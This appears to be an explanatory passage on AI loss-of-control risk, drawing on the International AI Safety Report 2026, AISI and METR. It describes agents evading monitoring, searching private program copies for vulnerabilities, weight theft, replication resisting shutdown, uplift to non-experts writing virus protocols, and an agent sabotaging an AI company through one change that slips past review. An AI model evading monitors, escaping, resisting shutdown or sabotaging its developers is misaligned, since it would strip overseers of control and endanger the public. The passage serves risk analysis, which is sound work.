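The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that an AI system would have to combine several abilities, in sequence and over long periods, to escape human control, and that "this level of integration and robustness is beyond current systems." It describes agents that fail on longer tasks, lose track of their progress and often can't adapt to unexpected obstacles.

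Parts of that February 2026 description already look dated, because the two Astra models later solved AISI's Zero Energy range. However, no security team was looking for them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes a deep disagreement among experts. Some think loss of control is implausible because AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behavior. Others consider human extinction plausible. Part of this disagreement is about d in the formula. If monitoring improves as fast as agents do, failed attempts will stay risky for the agents, and the need for robustness will remain a barrier. If agents learn to evade monitoring, they can fail many more times without being caught.

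Finding a vulnerability is very different from replicating, because an agent can search its own copy of a program, where defenders don't see its failures, and test whether a suspected weakness is real. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the agent has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one vulnerability in 500 attempts. Using the vulnerability against a defended organization may still take many steps, but the person who receives it can carry them out.

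*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that some single events could be almost impossible to reverse. If the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model became public, people could run it on unmonitored computers. Even if only a small group had the weights, it would be extremely difficult for authorities to verify that nobody had made another copy. Stealing weights may require a long intrusion, but it has to succeed only once. An accidental or deliberate release wouldn't require an agent.

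The same work says that a dangerous model able to replicate and adapt could be extraordinarily hard to shut down. It doesn't claim that replication alone makes a system dangerous, since some replicating systems might spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm.

In laboratory work, a person can make up for much of the model's unreliability. If the model's bad advice makes an experiment fail, the person can see the failure and describe what happened. According to AISI, the best models are up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. AISI also found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for a procedure involving viruses, compared with people who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have.

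These results show why an agent's inability to finish a long task alone is weak reassurance when a determined person is doing the work. They don't measure how often a non-expert would succeed in a laboratory, because carrying out a workable protocol also takes materials and practical skill.

According to METR, AI could contribute to a takeover through sabotage, without replicating. An agent that already works inside an AI company doesn't need to obtain computers or money, and undetected sabotage could make later risks harder to control. The agent might need to make only one harmful change, but that change would have to get past review, so human oversight can make this threat much harder to carry out. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it had not independently verified, that the model couldn't perform security-critical functions without some human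 oversight.
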